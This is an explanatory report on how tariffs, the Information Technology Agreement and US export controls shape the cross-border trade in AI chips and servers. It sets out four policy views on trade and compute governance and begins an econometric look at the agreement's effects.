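# Tariffs, trade agreements and the global spread of AI compute

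## How AI hardware is taxed and licensed when it crosses a border

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need a great deal of computing power, both for training and each time someone uses them. This computing power is called compute, as is the hardware that supplies it. The key component is the AI chip, a processor that does very many arithmetic operations in parallel, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia. Manufacturers combine AI chips with memory, networking, power supplies and cooling to make an AI server. An AI server is now often a full rack the size of a wardrobe, priced in the millions of dollars.

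Only a few places make AI hardware, so most countries have to import it, and governments have two main ways to affect who gets it. The importing country's government can charge a tariff (or import duty), a tax on goods at the border that is usually a percentage of their value. A supplying country's government can impose an export control, which requires sellers to get a licence before they send certain goods to certain places or users. Trade agreements firmly limit tariffs but limit export controls much less, and governments tend to defend those controls on grounds of national security.

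The World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments negotiate trade rules and settle trade disputes, estimates that goods that go into AI, from purified silicon to finished servers, made up $2.3 trillion of world trade in 2023 (*World Trade Report 2025*, 2025). In 2025 such goods were about a sixth of merchandise trade and accounted for almost half of its growth, according to eTrade for all (2026), a partnership of international agencies that work on digital trade.

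### One server's route

Suppose a data-centre company in Brazil orders a rack of AI chips. An American firm designed the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and a contract manufacturer in Malaysia builds the rack. Real supply chains have more stops (much of the memory comes from South Korea, for instance), but these are enough to show where governments can step in.

| Step | Who can tax it | Who can require a licence |
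|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines enter Taiwan | Taiwan | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States |
| Chips go from Taiwan to Malaysia | Malaysia | Taiwan, the United States |
| The finished rack goes from Malaysia to Brazil | Brazil | Malaysia, the United States, Brazil |
| The rack changes owner or use inside Brazil | No customs duty | The United States |

The United States appears in every row of the last column, even though the rack never enters the country, because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the US government claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if American technology, software or machinery was used to make them. Practically every advanced chip is made using American design software and chipmaking tools, so the US government has some control over most AI chips wherever they are.

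Malaysia could tax the chips as they arrive, but it has promised not to under an agreement on IT products, described in the next pages. Countries that have made no such promise often relieve the duty on components that will leave again inside a finished product. They either let factories work in free zones that count as outside the customs territory or refund the duty on export. Assembly hubs therefore rarely add much tax to a server, and the duty that matters is usually the one charged at its final destination.

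Brazil charges a tariff and internal taxes on imported AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have also required a licence to send AI chips to Brazil unless the user is an American-owned company, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Brazilian customs has no further role once the hardware is running, but the US rules still apply to re-exports, transfers within Brazil and some changes of use. The owner may therefore need a licence to sell a rack to another company in Brazil.

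### Codes and rates

Customs officers first classify a good under the Harmonized System (HS), an international list that gives every traded good a six-digit number. Nearly all countries use it, and individual countries add further digits. An AI chip on its own falls under heading 8542 (integrated circuits). A circuit board carrying the chip and memory normally falls under 8473 (parts for computers), where WTO economists list graphics cards, memory modules and cooling systems. A complete server falls under 8471 (computers).

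The same chip can face different import duties depending on how much assembly is done before it crosses the border. In 2018 Brazil charged an average of 1.6 percent on integrated circuits and 12.3 percent on computer products, according to the OECD's *The economic impact of joining the Information Technology Agreement*. These averages cover many products, so the rate on a particular server could be well above or below them. A gap like this gives companies a reason to import chips and do the assembly locally, which is often what the government intended.

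None of the three headings is specific to AI. Heading 8471 covers both office laptops and racks of H200s, which makes it hard to tax, exempt or even count AI hardware separately. When the US government put a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips and products containing them in January 2026, it had to name three subheadings (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) and add technical parameters that the products must also meet, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

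Each code can carry several tariff rates. The basic rule of the WTO is most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, under which a member that offers a tariff to one member must offer it to all. The MFN rate is therefore the standard rate and, according to the World Bank's *Types of Tariffs*, in practice the highest that WTO members charge one another.

Each country also has a bound rate, the highest MFN tariff it has promised the WTO it will charge on a product. The applied rate is the tariff it actually collects. A government can change the applied rate freely below the bound rate, provided it treats all members alike. To exceed the bound rate, it has to reopen negotiations and rebalance the concessions its partners made in return for the original promise, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The World Bank calls the gap between the two rates binding overhang. On the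 raw materials for AI hardware, low-income countries apply an average of 7 percent and have bound themselves to no more than 45 percent, while rich countries apply 3 percent and have bound themselves to no more than 20 percent, according to the WTO.

A tariff ceiling matters to a data-centre company even when the applied rate is lower, because chips age quickly. A company that imports a rack this year will want to replace it in perhaps five years, and it can't infer the duty on the replacement from today's applied rate.

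Applied duties on AI-related goods are generally low. The WTO's simple averages stayed at or below 11 percent in every income group from 2012 to 2023. Low-income countries charged the most, while the average among high-income countries fell from around 4 percent to 1 percent. Because these averages cover gases, acids and electrical switches as well as computers, they show the general level of duties but are a poor guide to the duty on any one rack.

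One way to pay less than the most-favored-nation (MFN) rate is to import under a preferential agreement, such as a free trade area or customs union, whose members charge each other lower duties or none. The goods must qualify under the agreement's rules of origin, which define where a product counts as having been made. Under some rules, a product qualifies if processing has moved it into a new tariff classification. An AI server rack assembled in Malaysia passes that test easily, because the chips and boards have become a computer. Other rules require the country to have added enough of the product's value, and the same rack might fail that test because chips from Taiwan make up most of its price. If it fails, the importer pays the MFN rate.

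The other way is an end-use exemption, which waives the duty because of what the importer will do with the product. Two buyers of identical racks can therefore owe different amounts of duty. The US duty of January 2026 has several such exemptions, including one for data centres in the United States. A government grants these exemptions by its own decision and can narrow or withdraw them the same way, without the negotiations that changing a bound rate would require.

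### The Information Technology Agreement

Most servers cross most borders duty-free, mainly because of the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). Twenty-nine governments concluded it at a WTO conference in Singapore in December 1996, but it would take effect only if participants accounted for 90 percent of world trade in IT products by April 1997. The original group accounted for 83 percent, and enough other countries signed in time to close the gap (Anderson and Mohs 2010, *The Information Technology Agreement*). Members then cut their duties to zero in four equal steps by 2000, though several developing countries took until 2005 on some products. The change was drastic for a few members, including India, whose average applied duty on the listed goods had been 36.3 percent and whose bound rate had been 66.4 percent.

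The agreement covers computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment, software, scientific instruments and the machines that make chips. One attachment lists products by HS code. A second describes certain products in words, including computers, and these are duty-free however customs offices classify them. This helps because the HS has been revised five times since 1996, and the agreement's codes predate those revisions. Members were still working out how to classify 22 IT products in May 2025, according to the WTO's *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce* (2025). In 2015 more than 50 members agreed on an expansion, usually called ITA 2, which removes duties on 201 more products, including newer kinds of semiconductor and more chipmaking equipment.

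ITA members apply the zero rate on an MFN basis, to imports from every WTO member, whether or not that country has signed. A Brazilian computer maker can sell to Germany duty-free although Brazil has never joined. Since a country's exporters benefit even if it stays out, it joins to give its own users cheaper imports (studies generally find that the ITA lowered prices) and to make its low tariffs hard to reverse.

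Anderson and Mohs note that the WTO's Information Technology Agreement provides for consultations on non-tariff barriers but commits members only to eliminating tariffs. Those commitments don't cover import licensing. India, a member since 1997, requires import licences for personal computers, tablets and other electronics, which China and Japan questioned in a WTO committee in 2024, according to the WTO's *Annual Report* (2025).

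The Information Technology Agreement had 82 members in 2025, accounting for about 97 percent of world trade in IT goods. By April 2026 it had 83, counting each European Union country separately, according to *Vietnam starts negotiations to join expanded Information Technology Agreement*, a report by Viet Nam's state broadcaster, VOV. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were original members. China joined in 2003, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both now large buyers of AI chips, joined in 2006 and 2007. Most poorer countries have not joined. About 86 percent of the WTO's high-income members belong, compared with 27 percent of its lower-middle-income members and 5 percent of its low-income members. Laos was the first least developed country to join either the original agreement or the expanded one, and it joined both.

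Countries that stay out can still have low duties. Mexico lowered its tariffs on these goods unilaterally, and Chile did so through preferential agreements. Brazil and Argentina kept theirs, which the OECD calculates averaged 11.6 and 10.2 percent in 2018. Both belong to Mercosur, a customs union with a common external tariff, so neither can easily cut its duties alone. Data centres also buy equipment besides racks, and Brazil's average duty that year was 17.4 percent on transformers, converters and inductors, and 14.2 percent on insulated cables.

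### What the buyer ends up paying

The usual measure of all this is the landed cost, meaning what imported equipment costs the buyer by the time it is on the premises:

landed cost = (price + freight + insurance) × (1 + duty rate) + unrecoverable tax

As an illustration in round numbers, the rack costs $2.94 million at the factory, $50,000 to fly in and $10,000 to insure, for a total of $3 million at the border. The last column adds a 15 percent value-added tax for a buyer who cannot reclaim it.

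| Duty rate | Duty | Landed cost | Landed cost with 15% unrecoverable tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $3.00 million | $3.45 million |
| 10% | $300,000 | $3.30 million | $3.795 million |
| 25% | $750,000 | $3.75 million | $4.3125 million |

The last column grows faster than the one before it because tax offices generally charge value-added tax on the price including duty. A 25 percent duty costs the buyer $750,000 without the tax and $862,500 with it. Commercial companies can usually reclaim value-added tax, but universities, hospitals and government bodies often cannot, so the same tariff tends to cost public research more than it costs a cloud company.

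When a company's budget is fixed, a duty reduces the amount of compute it can buy. A company with $300 million to spend on racks gets 100 of them at zero duty, 90 at 10 percent (with some money left over) and 80 at 25 percent. In general, a duty rate of *t* shrinks the purchase by a fraction *t*/(1 + *t*), so a 25 percent tariff removes a fifth of the racks rather than a quarter.

These figures assume that the seller does not lower its price to absorb part of the duty, which seems reasonable while AI chips are scarce but less so if the shortage ends. They also assume that customs includes freight and insurance in the value of the goods, as most countries do. The United States excludes international freight and insurance, so a 25 percent duty on this rack would come to $735,000 there.

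### Tariffs, export controls and compute governance

A tariff raises the price of AI hardware, so a Brazilian company willing to pay the extra gets its server rack, and the Brazilian treasury gets the money. Under an export control, an official in the supplying country can refuse to license the sale at any price, and then nobody collects anything. The official can also approve the sale with conditions on who uses the machine, where and for what, which a customs duty can hardly do.

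Import duties and export licence requirements also differ in who can remove them. Brazil could abolish its duty on servers, although strictly it would have to do so with its Mercosur partners. It can only try to persuade Washington to lift an American licence requirement or grant the licences, perhaps by offering something in return. Much of the recent bargaining over AI chips has consisted of such attempts.

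Importing states sometimes require licences too, as India's case shows, and supplying states can tax exports, since only a few WTO members have made binding commitments about export taxes. Restrictions by quota, licence or ban have grown fastest, however. The WTO counted nearly 500 such measures on AI-related goods in 2024, of which 43 percent applied to exports, compared with 38 percent of the measures on other goods. The count is good evidence of a trend but reveals little about chips in particular, because it includes chemicals and telephone equipment and only about half of WTO members report their measures.

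Licensing officials, unlike customs officials, judge chips by performance. The main US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. In 2023, the United States set the threshold for its strictest category of chip at a TPP of 4,800.

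Export controls on AI chips are the most developed form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or setting conditions on access to compute. Its advocates chose hardware because it is easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. A rack of AI chips weighs more than a tonne and comes from one of a very small number of factories.

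A state can keep a product from a buyer only if the buyer cannot get it elsewhere, and for advanced AI chips that has been close to true at several successive stages of production. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The result is governance leverage, which is a state's ability to shape what others do with AI because they depend on hardware or market access that it controls.

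Leverage of this kind can weaken with use, because every refusal gives the buyer a reason to find or build another source. The WTO gives the example of rare earths, metals whose production China dominates. After China restricted exports in the early 2010s, industries elsewhere that depended on the metals innovated, and demand for the Chinese supply fell permanently. Replacing TSMC is much harder than replacing a rare earth in a magnet, so the same shift should be slower for chips, but China has been spending heavily on it.

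The United States began seriously restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to send advanced AI chips, and the tools to make them, to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, models for the Chinese market that kept most of the computing power but stayed under the rule's limit on how fast chips exchange data. A year later BIS closed that gap by switching to TPP, and it extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries through which chips might reach China. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system. Close partners would have been mostly free to buy chips, countries under US arms embargoes would have been shut out, and nearly everyone in between would have faced limits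 on quantity. Chip companies and several allied governments protested. In May 2025, just before the rule's main requirements were to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

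## Four views of what trade regimes do to AI compute

Duties, exemptions and licences affect what a rack of AI chips costs and who may buy it. People who study or make trade policy disagree about the wider effects, and most of their views fall into four groups. Two concern who gains AI capability, meaning the compute a country has and the people and companies able to use it or make it. Supporters of open trade think low duties spread capability, while supporters of protection think duties help a country build its own. The other two concern compute governance. The leverage view is that a government can use access to its market to get other governments to help enforce export controls. The erosion view is that bringing export controls into trade bargaining weakens them.

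### Open trade spreads capability

The WTO's staff and many technology industry associations hold this view. They argue that dropping the duty on servers makes them cheaper for hospitals, banks and start-ups, which then get more machines sooner and do more work with them. They add that local factories can import parts duty-free, so their products cost less abroad and electronics companies become more willing to place some of their assembly in the country.

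The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case at length in its report on expanding the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). It argues that a country gains far more from using information technology than from making it, and that this kind of capital raises a firm's productivity three to seven times as much as other capital does. If so, a tariff on computers is one of the worst taxes a government could choose, because it falls on something that makes every other business more productive. ITIF also argues that countries outside the ITA have become much less involved in making electronics since 1997, largely because duties made their components more expensive.

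Some of the evidence behind this is a poor match for AI hardware. One study that ITIF relies on measured a country's use of technology by counting internet users, broadband lines and mobile phones. A small duty may well deter some of the millions of people who buy phones, but the few companies and ministries that buy AI racks have other concerns, such as whether the local grid can power them.

In *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, WTO economists Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to AI. They estimate that AI could make world trade 34 to 37 percent larger by 2040 than it would otherwise be. They expect AI to lower trade costs, create services that companies can sell abroad and raise productivity most in industries that already trade heavily. Their scenarios differ in how far poorer economies catch up technologically, and they stress that policy will determine who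 shares in the gains.

The WTO's recommendations include wider membership of the ITA, according to *AI could boost global trade by 40% by 2040*, a report by the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV. But governments have increased their use of licences and quotas. There were nearly 500 such restrictions on AI-related goods in 2024, up from 130 in 2012, according to eTrade for all.

The WTO's new index of openness in AI trade policy goes beyond customs duties to cover barriers to trade in services and limits on moving data across borders, according to CADE's *WTO report notes AI’s potential benefit to trade if divides are addressed*. A country with duty-free servers could still score badly if it kept out foreign cloud companies. eTrade for all lists ways to join the supply chain other than assembling racks, including minerals, energy, data hosting and adapting AI models to local use.

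A group of companies has proposed a third round of the ITA covering more than 400 further products, including lithium-ion batteries, low-voltage switchboards and cables with connectors, all of which data centres need. ITIF forecasts that after ten years this expansion would have added growth equal to 2.5 percent of GDP in India, 2.3 percent in Kenya, 2.0 percent in Pakistan and 1.7 percent in Nigeria. The United States would gain 0.8 percent and Malaysia less than 0.1 percent.

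The effects on government revenue would be less even. In ITIF's model, India gains nearly twice as much in extra income tax as it loses in duties, but Thailand recovers only 35 percent of its loss and Viet Nam 23 percent. These figures depend on the assumptions that cheaper equipment leads to more purchases and that more purchases lead to growth, so they show what the open-trade view implies but are not much evidence for it.

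If the view is right, countries that drop their duties should install more compute within a few years than similar countries that keep them, and should gain more of the assembly work. The view would be weakened if countries that joined the ITA had bought no more computers than their neighbours, or if sellers had kept the savings by raising their prices.

### Protection builds capability

Supporters of protection argue that it builds local manufacturing. When a government sets a higher duty on finished computers than on the chips inside them, as Brazil does, or requires a licence to import laptops, as India does, companies respond by assembling inside the country. Assembly trains technicians and gives local suppliers a customer, and some of those suppliers learn to make more complex products. The government can also waive the duty for a company that promises to train engineers or buy local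 components. Users pay more for some years, but the country gains its own manufacturers and depends less on a foreign supplier who might cut it off.

In the January 2026 essay *More Than Trade*, Muzaffar, a development economist at the University of London, uses the example of Malaysia to argue against simply letting foreign companies in and waiting for skills to spread. Malaysia's three largest listed chip companies mostly package and test chips or supply equipment, and each invests about $60 million a year on average. Intel, which also has plants in Malaysia, invested about $23.9 billion in 2024, roughly 400 times as much.

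Companies as small as Malaysia's are unlikely to reach the more advanced stages of chipmaking on their own, and large foreign firms have good reasons to keep their best engineering at home. The state therefore has to bargain when a foreign company wants something from it, usually when the company arrives or expands. It can then ask for training, contracts for local suppliers and more advanced work.

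Muzaffar's examples of countries that moved up in this way are South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. They are weak evidence for tariffs themselves. All three were original members of the ITA (though South Korea and Taiwan had built strong chip industries by then), and Singapore, as Muzaffar says, relied heavily on foreign investment. Their governments steered credit, research institutes or skills. One can accept that this steering worked and still doubt that a duty on servers would do any of it.

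The United States has recently made a similar case from a much stronger position, since its companies already design most of the leading chips. In *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, the proclamation that imposed the 25 percent duty of January 2026, the White House notes that the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. It argues that a break in foreign supply could therefore strain the country's industry and armed forces.

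The first stage of the planned remedy was a narrow duty on advanced AI chips. For the second, after negotiations with supplier countries, the Commerce Secretary recommended a broader, "significant" tariff on semiconductors, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, sets out the general doctrine in its *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It argues that the United States should make more of what it consumes, because production brings higher wages, more innovation and greater security.

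The duty exempts chips for American data centres, research and start-ups, among other uses. American officials seem to agree with the open-trade side that a tax on compute slows down the people who use it. They are betting that, even with these exemptions, the duty will encourage companies to build factories in the United States.

High prices in the early years are not evidence against protection, since its supporters expect them. If protection works, protected makers should later be able to sell at close to the world price without the duty, and the country's own factories should supply a growing share of its compute. The country has learned little from a plant that closes as soon as the duty ends. Supporters seldom say how long to wait for these results. The White House proclamation required a report on the market for data-centre chips by July 2026 but set no date by which domestic production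 should have grown.

Supporters of open trade and protectionists disagree partly because they measure AI capability differently, either by how much AI hardware a country uses or by how much it makes. Suppose one country imports 100,000 AI chips and makes none, while another makes 10,000 mediocre chips and imports few. ITIF would call the first more capable, and a Brazilian industrial planner might well choose the second. Once both sides specify which measure they mean, a narrower disagreement remains. Open-trade economists expect heavy users to start producing at least some parts, while protectionists think new producers need protection from imports at first.

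### Trade tools strengthen control

An export licence covers a declared sale, but much of what can go wrong happens later, in countries where the supplying government has no police powers. The main danger is diversion, the passing of controlled goods to an unlicensed buyer or country. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over a server rack in a Malaysian warehouse, but Malaysian officers have to inspect it. Their government gains little from this work, because inspections cost money and turning away Chinese customers loses business. Local companies may also see a chance to backfill, which means selling customers what American firms are not allowed to sell them.

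People who hold the leverage view want to use tariffs to give partner governments a reason to act. Many exporting countries depend on American buyers, so Washington can offer lower tariffs to governments that help and threaten the others with higher ones. The licence system alone gives it less leverage, because a country that buys few AI chips loses little if Washington refuses to license them.

The Trump administration adopted this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces the plan with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The plan recommends that the United States encourage its partners to follow American controls. If the partners' companies sell what American companies no longer can, it recommends using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which are tariffs on one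 country because of its dealings with another.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has made the same case for trade agreements. In *US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on the Future of Trade Policy* (2026), the Hudson Institute's transcript of a public interview, he describes economic security provisions as new to trade agreements and says the United States could use them for leverage if it needed to. In June 2026, he told lawmakers that other countries had opened their markets because of tariff pressure and "not due to moral suasion", according to the Indian news site New Kerala (2026). He was speaking of market access for American exports, but the Action Plan relies on the same pressure to win cooperation on chips.

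The main instrument is the agreement on reciprocal trade, a bilateral deal that ties tariff rates to commitments by the partner. The United States began signing these agreements in 2025 and, according to USTR, had signed eight by February 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. Of these partners, Taiwan and Malaysia matter most for AI hardware.

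In the October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia made export-control commitments in exchange for tariff terms. *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by the American Presidency Project, commits Malaysia to align with all unilateral US export controls and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not backfill, meaning supply what those controls stop US companies from selling. The United States set its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted a list of products, according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

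Besides the tariff rate, the deal offers Malaysia a second reward, in a vague clause saying that the United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers US export controls. *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025), an analysis from a Malaysian research institute, suggests that this could mean easier access to advanced AI chips.

The Malaysian government's defence of the deal gives the leverage view some support, because it shows that the government signed to keep its access to the American market. Without an agreement, Malaysian goods would have faced a tariff of 24 percent or more, according to the trade ministry (MITI) leaflet *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Malaysia's semiconductor exports to the United States, worth 56.2 billion ringgit in 2024, would also have risked a high American duty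 on chips.

The same leaflet gives reasons for caution. In it, MITI assured Malaysians that the article on export controls merely provides for cooperation, subject to Malaysian law, and did not mention the promise to align. A government can sign an agreement to gain market access and then do as little as possible to carry it out.

Signed agreements are therefore weak evidence for the leverage view. If that view is right, countries with these agreements should pass laws, inspect shipments and prosecute resellers more often than similar countries without them, and fewer chips should be diverted. Yin points out that Malaysia already had a law on strategic exports, and that its cooperation with the United States under that law had recently extended to AI chips, so a fair test would have to isolate what the agreement added.

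Some people accept the bargain but dislike the threats. Emily Kilcrease, who directs the economic security programme at CNAS, wants more incentives, such as faster licensing for countries that tighten their controls towards third-party threats. She argues that controls reaching into other countries are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to get around, and that Washington should use them sparingly. On this view, a partner that wants chips and gets them quickly will enforce controls better than one that fears a tariff.

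### Trade bargaining weakens control

A government that restricts exports of a chip on security grounds claims that certain buyers should not have it at any price. If it later allows the sale in return for money or a concession on something else, the buyer may well conclude that the refusal was a negotiating position and hold out for better terms next time. Officials at home may begin to count on the revenue. Governments that have stopped their own companies from selling to China, as the Netherlands and Japan have with some chipmaking machines, may wonder why they should continue.

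Critics of licensed chip sales to China fear that this has begun. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed its restriction on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Geoffrey Gertz, a senior fellow at CNAS, wrote that the reversal had left many allies with questions about American chip strategy.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department eased the criteria for licensing sales of the more powerful H200 to China. A day later, the White House announced the 25 percent duty on chips that enter the United States on their way to Chinese customers. The duty appears to have been a condition of the sales, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's note *From Chips to Minerals* (2026). If so, an import duty is serving as a fee for an export licence.

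Partners who feel squeezed may also weaken controls. Yin objects that the Malaysian agreement has no procedure for settling disputes, which leaves Washington largely to judge whether Malaysia has complied. Under the deal as signed in 2025, the earlier, higher tariff would also return if Malaysia left. Yin notes that the United States used to make such deals with close security partners, whereas most people regard Malaysia and Cambodia as neutral. Muzaffar adds that alignment could lead Malaysian firms and agencies to treat non-US partners as risky, even where those partners would help the country learn.

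These complaints suggest that American pressure works, at least for now. They support the argument about erosion only if the pressure also drives the partner away. A government that complies under pressure may enforce American rules half-heartedly and buy from someone else as soon as it can. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, reports that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and he expects the worry to spread to AI.

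How much this matters depends on whether countries can buy from anyone else. The American AI Exports Program exists to keep them from turning to China, but it was still in its early stages a year after its announcement, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), a paper from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin. GPPi also notes that Chinese developers have released several models near the technological frontier as open weights, which anyone can download and run. A ministry can switch to one of those fairly quickly, but replacing American-designed chips would be much harder. The hardware side of this erosion should therefore be slow, and a few years without visible change would not disprove it.

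People who hold the erosion view expect one paid exception to lead to others, allied governments to loosen their own controls, and buyers in partner countries to order more Chinese chips. They would be wrong about much of this if the United States sold H200s to China for several years while Dutch and Japanese controls stayed just as tight.

### Holding more than one view

The open trade and protection views disagree about who gains capability, while the leverage and erosion views disagree about governance, so a person can hold one from each pair. USTR combines protection with leverage, as its officials want tariffs both to bring back factories and to win security commitments. Muzaffar combines protection with something close to the erosion view. An economist might combine open trade with leverage by supporting duty-free trade within a group of countries that all enforce the same chip controls,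 with the zero duty as the reward for joining. A chip company that objects to both tariffs and licence limits is likely to combine open trade with erosion.

Some combinations are hard to carry out, however, because they need the same tariff to serve two purposes. A tariff meant to attract factories has to last, since nobody builds a chip plant in response to a duty that may be removed in the next round of talks, but a tariff meant to win cooperation has to be negotiable. The agreements on reciprocal trade tried to do both by lowering the American rate and keeping part of it. Malaysia's agreement left a 19 percent rate on many goods, which was a smaller reward for cooperating than a zero rate would have been.

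Open trade and leverage also conflict. Under the ITA, the United States promised duty-free entry for computers and semiconductors to every WTO member, so it has no lower rate to offer on those goods. It has to threaten a new duty, as it did with chips, before it can bargain with tariffs on them.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to eight questions that evidence can help to answer.

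1. Do import duties change how much compute a country installs? Supporters of open trade expect a large effect, especially in poorer countries with high rates. Nearly thirty years of the ITA provide evidence on ordinary computers, and the harder part is deciding how far it applies to AI racks.

2. Does protection produce makers who can survive without it? Brazil and India have both tried. Supporters need to show companies that outlived their shelter, and critics need to show that users lost more than the makers gained.

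3. Do tariffs change where companies build AI data centres? A duty that a company can avoid by building in another country may drive the investment away. Washington exempted chips for American data centres, which suggests that it saw the danger.

4. How much do duties matter beside capital, electricity and waiting for a licence? If they matter very little, open traders and protectionists are arguing over a small item on the bill, though the governance dispute would be as important as before.

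5. Can customs officers see the chips at all, when AI racks and office laptops share a heading? A company can also rent chips in another country by remote access, meaning that it uses them over a network and imports nothing. Tariffs and border checks work less well the more common this becomes, whichever view a government holds.

6. Does market access buy cooperation on export controls? The leverage view implies new laws, inspections and prosecutions in countries that sign. The erosion view implies promises on paper and a search for other suppliers.

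7. Does charging for access to controlled chips erode the control? Here the evidence is the behaviour of Chinese buyers, allied governments and American officials after the H200 decision, and in particular whether the next, better chip stays off the market.

8. Does trade law limit any of this? The ITA and the WTO's rule of equal treatment seem to rule out much of what the United States is doing, but governments claim wide exceptions for national security. Domestic law can also take the lever away. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 on the emergency powers behind the first reciprocal tariffs. Greer, in *Opening Statement of Ambassador Jamieson Greer Before the House Appropriations Committee*, told Congress that the president had imposed a temporary replacement within hours. Partners must now judge how long any American tariff threat will last before they decide what it is worth to avoid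 it.

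## What the duty-free IT agreement did to trade in computers

Ordinary computers provide the best evidence on whether import duties change how much compute a country installs, because from 1997 the ITA removed the duty on them in some countries while others kept theirs.

Anderson and Mohs calculate that trade in goods covered by the agreement, counting both exports and imports, grew from $1.2 trillion in 1996 to $4.0 trillion in 2008, or about 10 percent a year, compared with 7 percent for manufactures in general. In *20 Years of the Information Technology Agreement*, the WTO credits the agreement with wider access to computers, phones and semiconductors around the world, and adds in one chapter, *The ITA and the international digital economy* (2017), that lower costs led people to use more new technology.

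Exports of goods covered by the agreement more than tripled in its first twenty years and reached 15 percent of all merchandise exports, according to Lithuania's mission in Geneva in *World Trade Organisation celebrates 20th anniversary of the Information Technology Agreement*. Anderson and Mohs put the share at 13.8 percent in 1996, so most of the tripling only kept pace with world trade, and these totals don't show that the tariff cuts caused the growth. But a dollar bought far more computing power by the end of the period, so the number of machines grew much faster than their value.

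Falling prices are also the obvious rival to the ITA as an explanation for the spread of computers. The American consumer price index for personal computers fell 96 percent between 1997 and 2015, according to official figures quoted in ITIF's *How an Information Technology Agreement 3.0 Would Bolster Global Economic Growth*. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn (2018), in *Peeling Away the Layers*, find that founding members and others who sought membership charged an average of 2.5 percent on covered goods the year before they joined, while later, more reluctant members charged 3.9 percent. Removing even the higher duty takes less than 4 percent off the price. Computers would have spread widely without the ITA, so the question is how much it added.

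Some countries also did well outside the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). Mexico never joined but was the eighth-largest exporter of covered goods in 2008, thanks to its own tariff cuts and its trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Russia was in neither the ITA nor the WTO, and its imports of these goods grew by 39 percent a year from 2001 to 2008. China was already the third-largest exporter when it joined in 2003.

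### Separating the tariff from everything else

Economists usually approach such questions with a gravity equation, so called because trade between two countries grows with the size of both and shrinks with the cost of moving goods between them. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn use a version that, for one product in one year, comes to this:

imports = (Y × E ÷ W) × (T ÷ (Π × P))^(1 − σ)

Y is the selling country's output of the product, E is what the buying country spends on it, and W is world output. If Taiwan makes 40 percent of the world's circuit boards and Kenya spends $10 million a year on them, the first bracket predicts that Kenya will buy $4 million worth from Taiwan each year.

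The second bracket adjusts for trade costs. T is the cost of trade between the two countries, including freight and duty. Π is the average barrier the seller faces across all its markets, and P is the average barrier the buyer faces across all its suppliers. These averages are included because buyers compare suppliers, so Kenya will buy more from Taiwan at a given cost if every other supplier is expensive too. σ measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. It is greater than 1, so the exponent is negative and a higher T means less trade. If σ were 2, a 10 percent rise in T alone would cut trade by about 9 percent.

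The ITA is awkward to study this way because members drop the duty for every WTO country at once. A duty that is the same for all suppliers gives Kenya no reason to prefer one over another, and it disappears into P. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn therefore work in two steps. They first estimate trade between every pair of countries, product by product and year by year, and extract a figure for how much each country buys of each product from the world as a whole. (They extract a matching figure for each exporter.) They then try to explain the importers' figures:

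purchases = β₁ × ln(1 + duty) + β₂ × [duty is zero] + β₃ × [ITA member, covered product] + controls

Each square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The controls remove the effects of anything that happened to the whole country that year, such as a recession, and of the country's usual tendency to buy a lot or a little of each product. They also remove anything that happened to the product worldwide that year, which accounts for the fall in computer prices, provided the fall affected all countries in much the same way.

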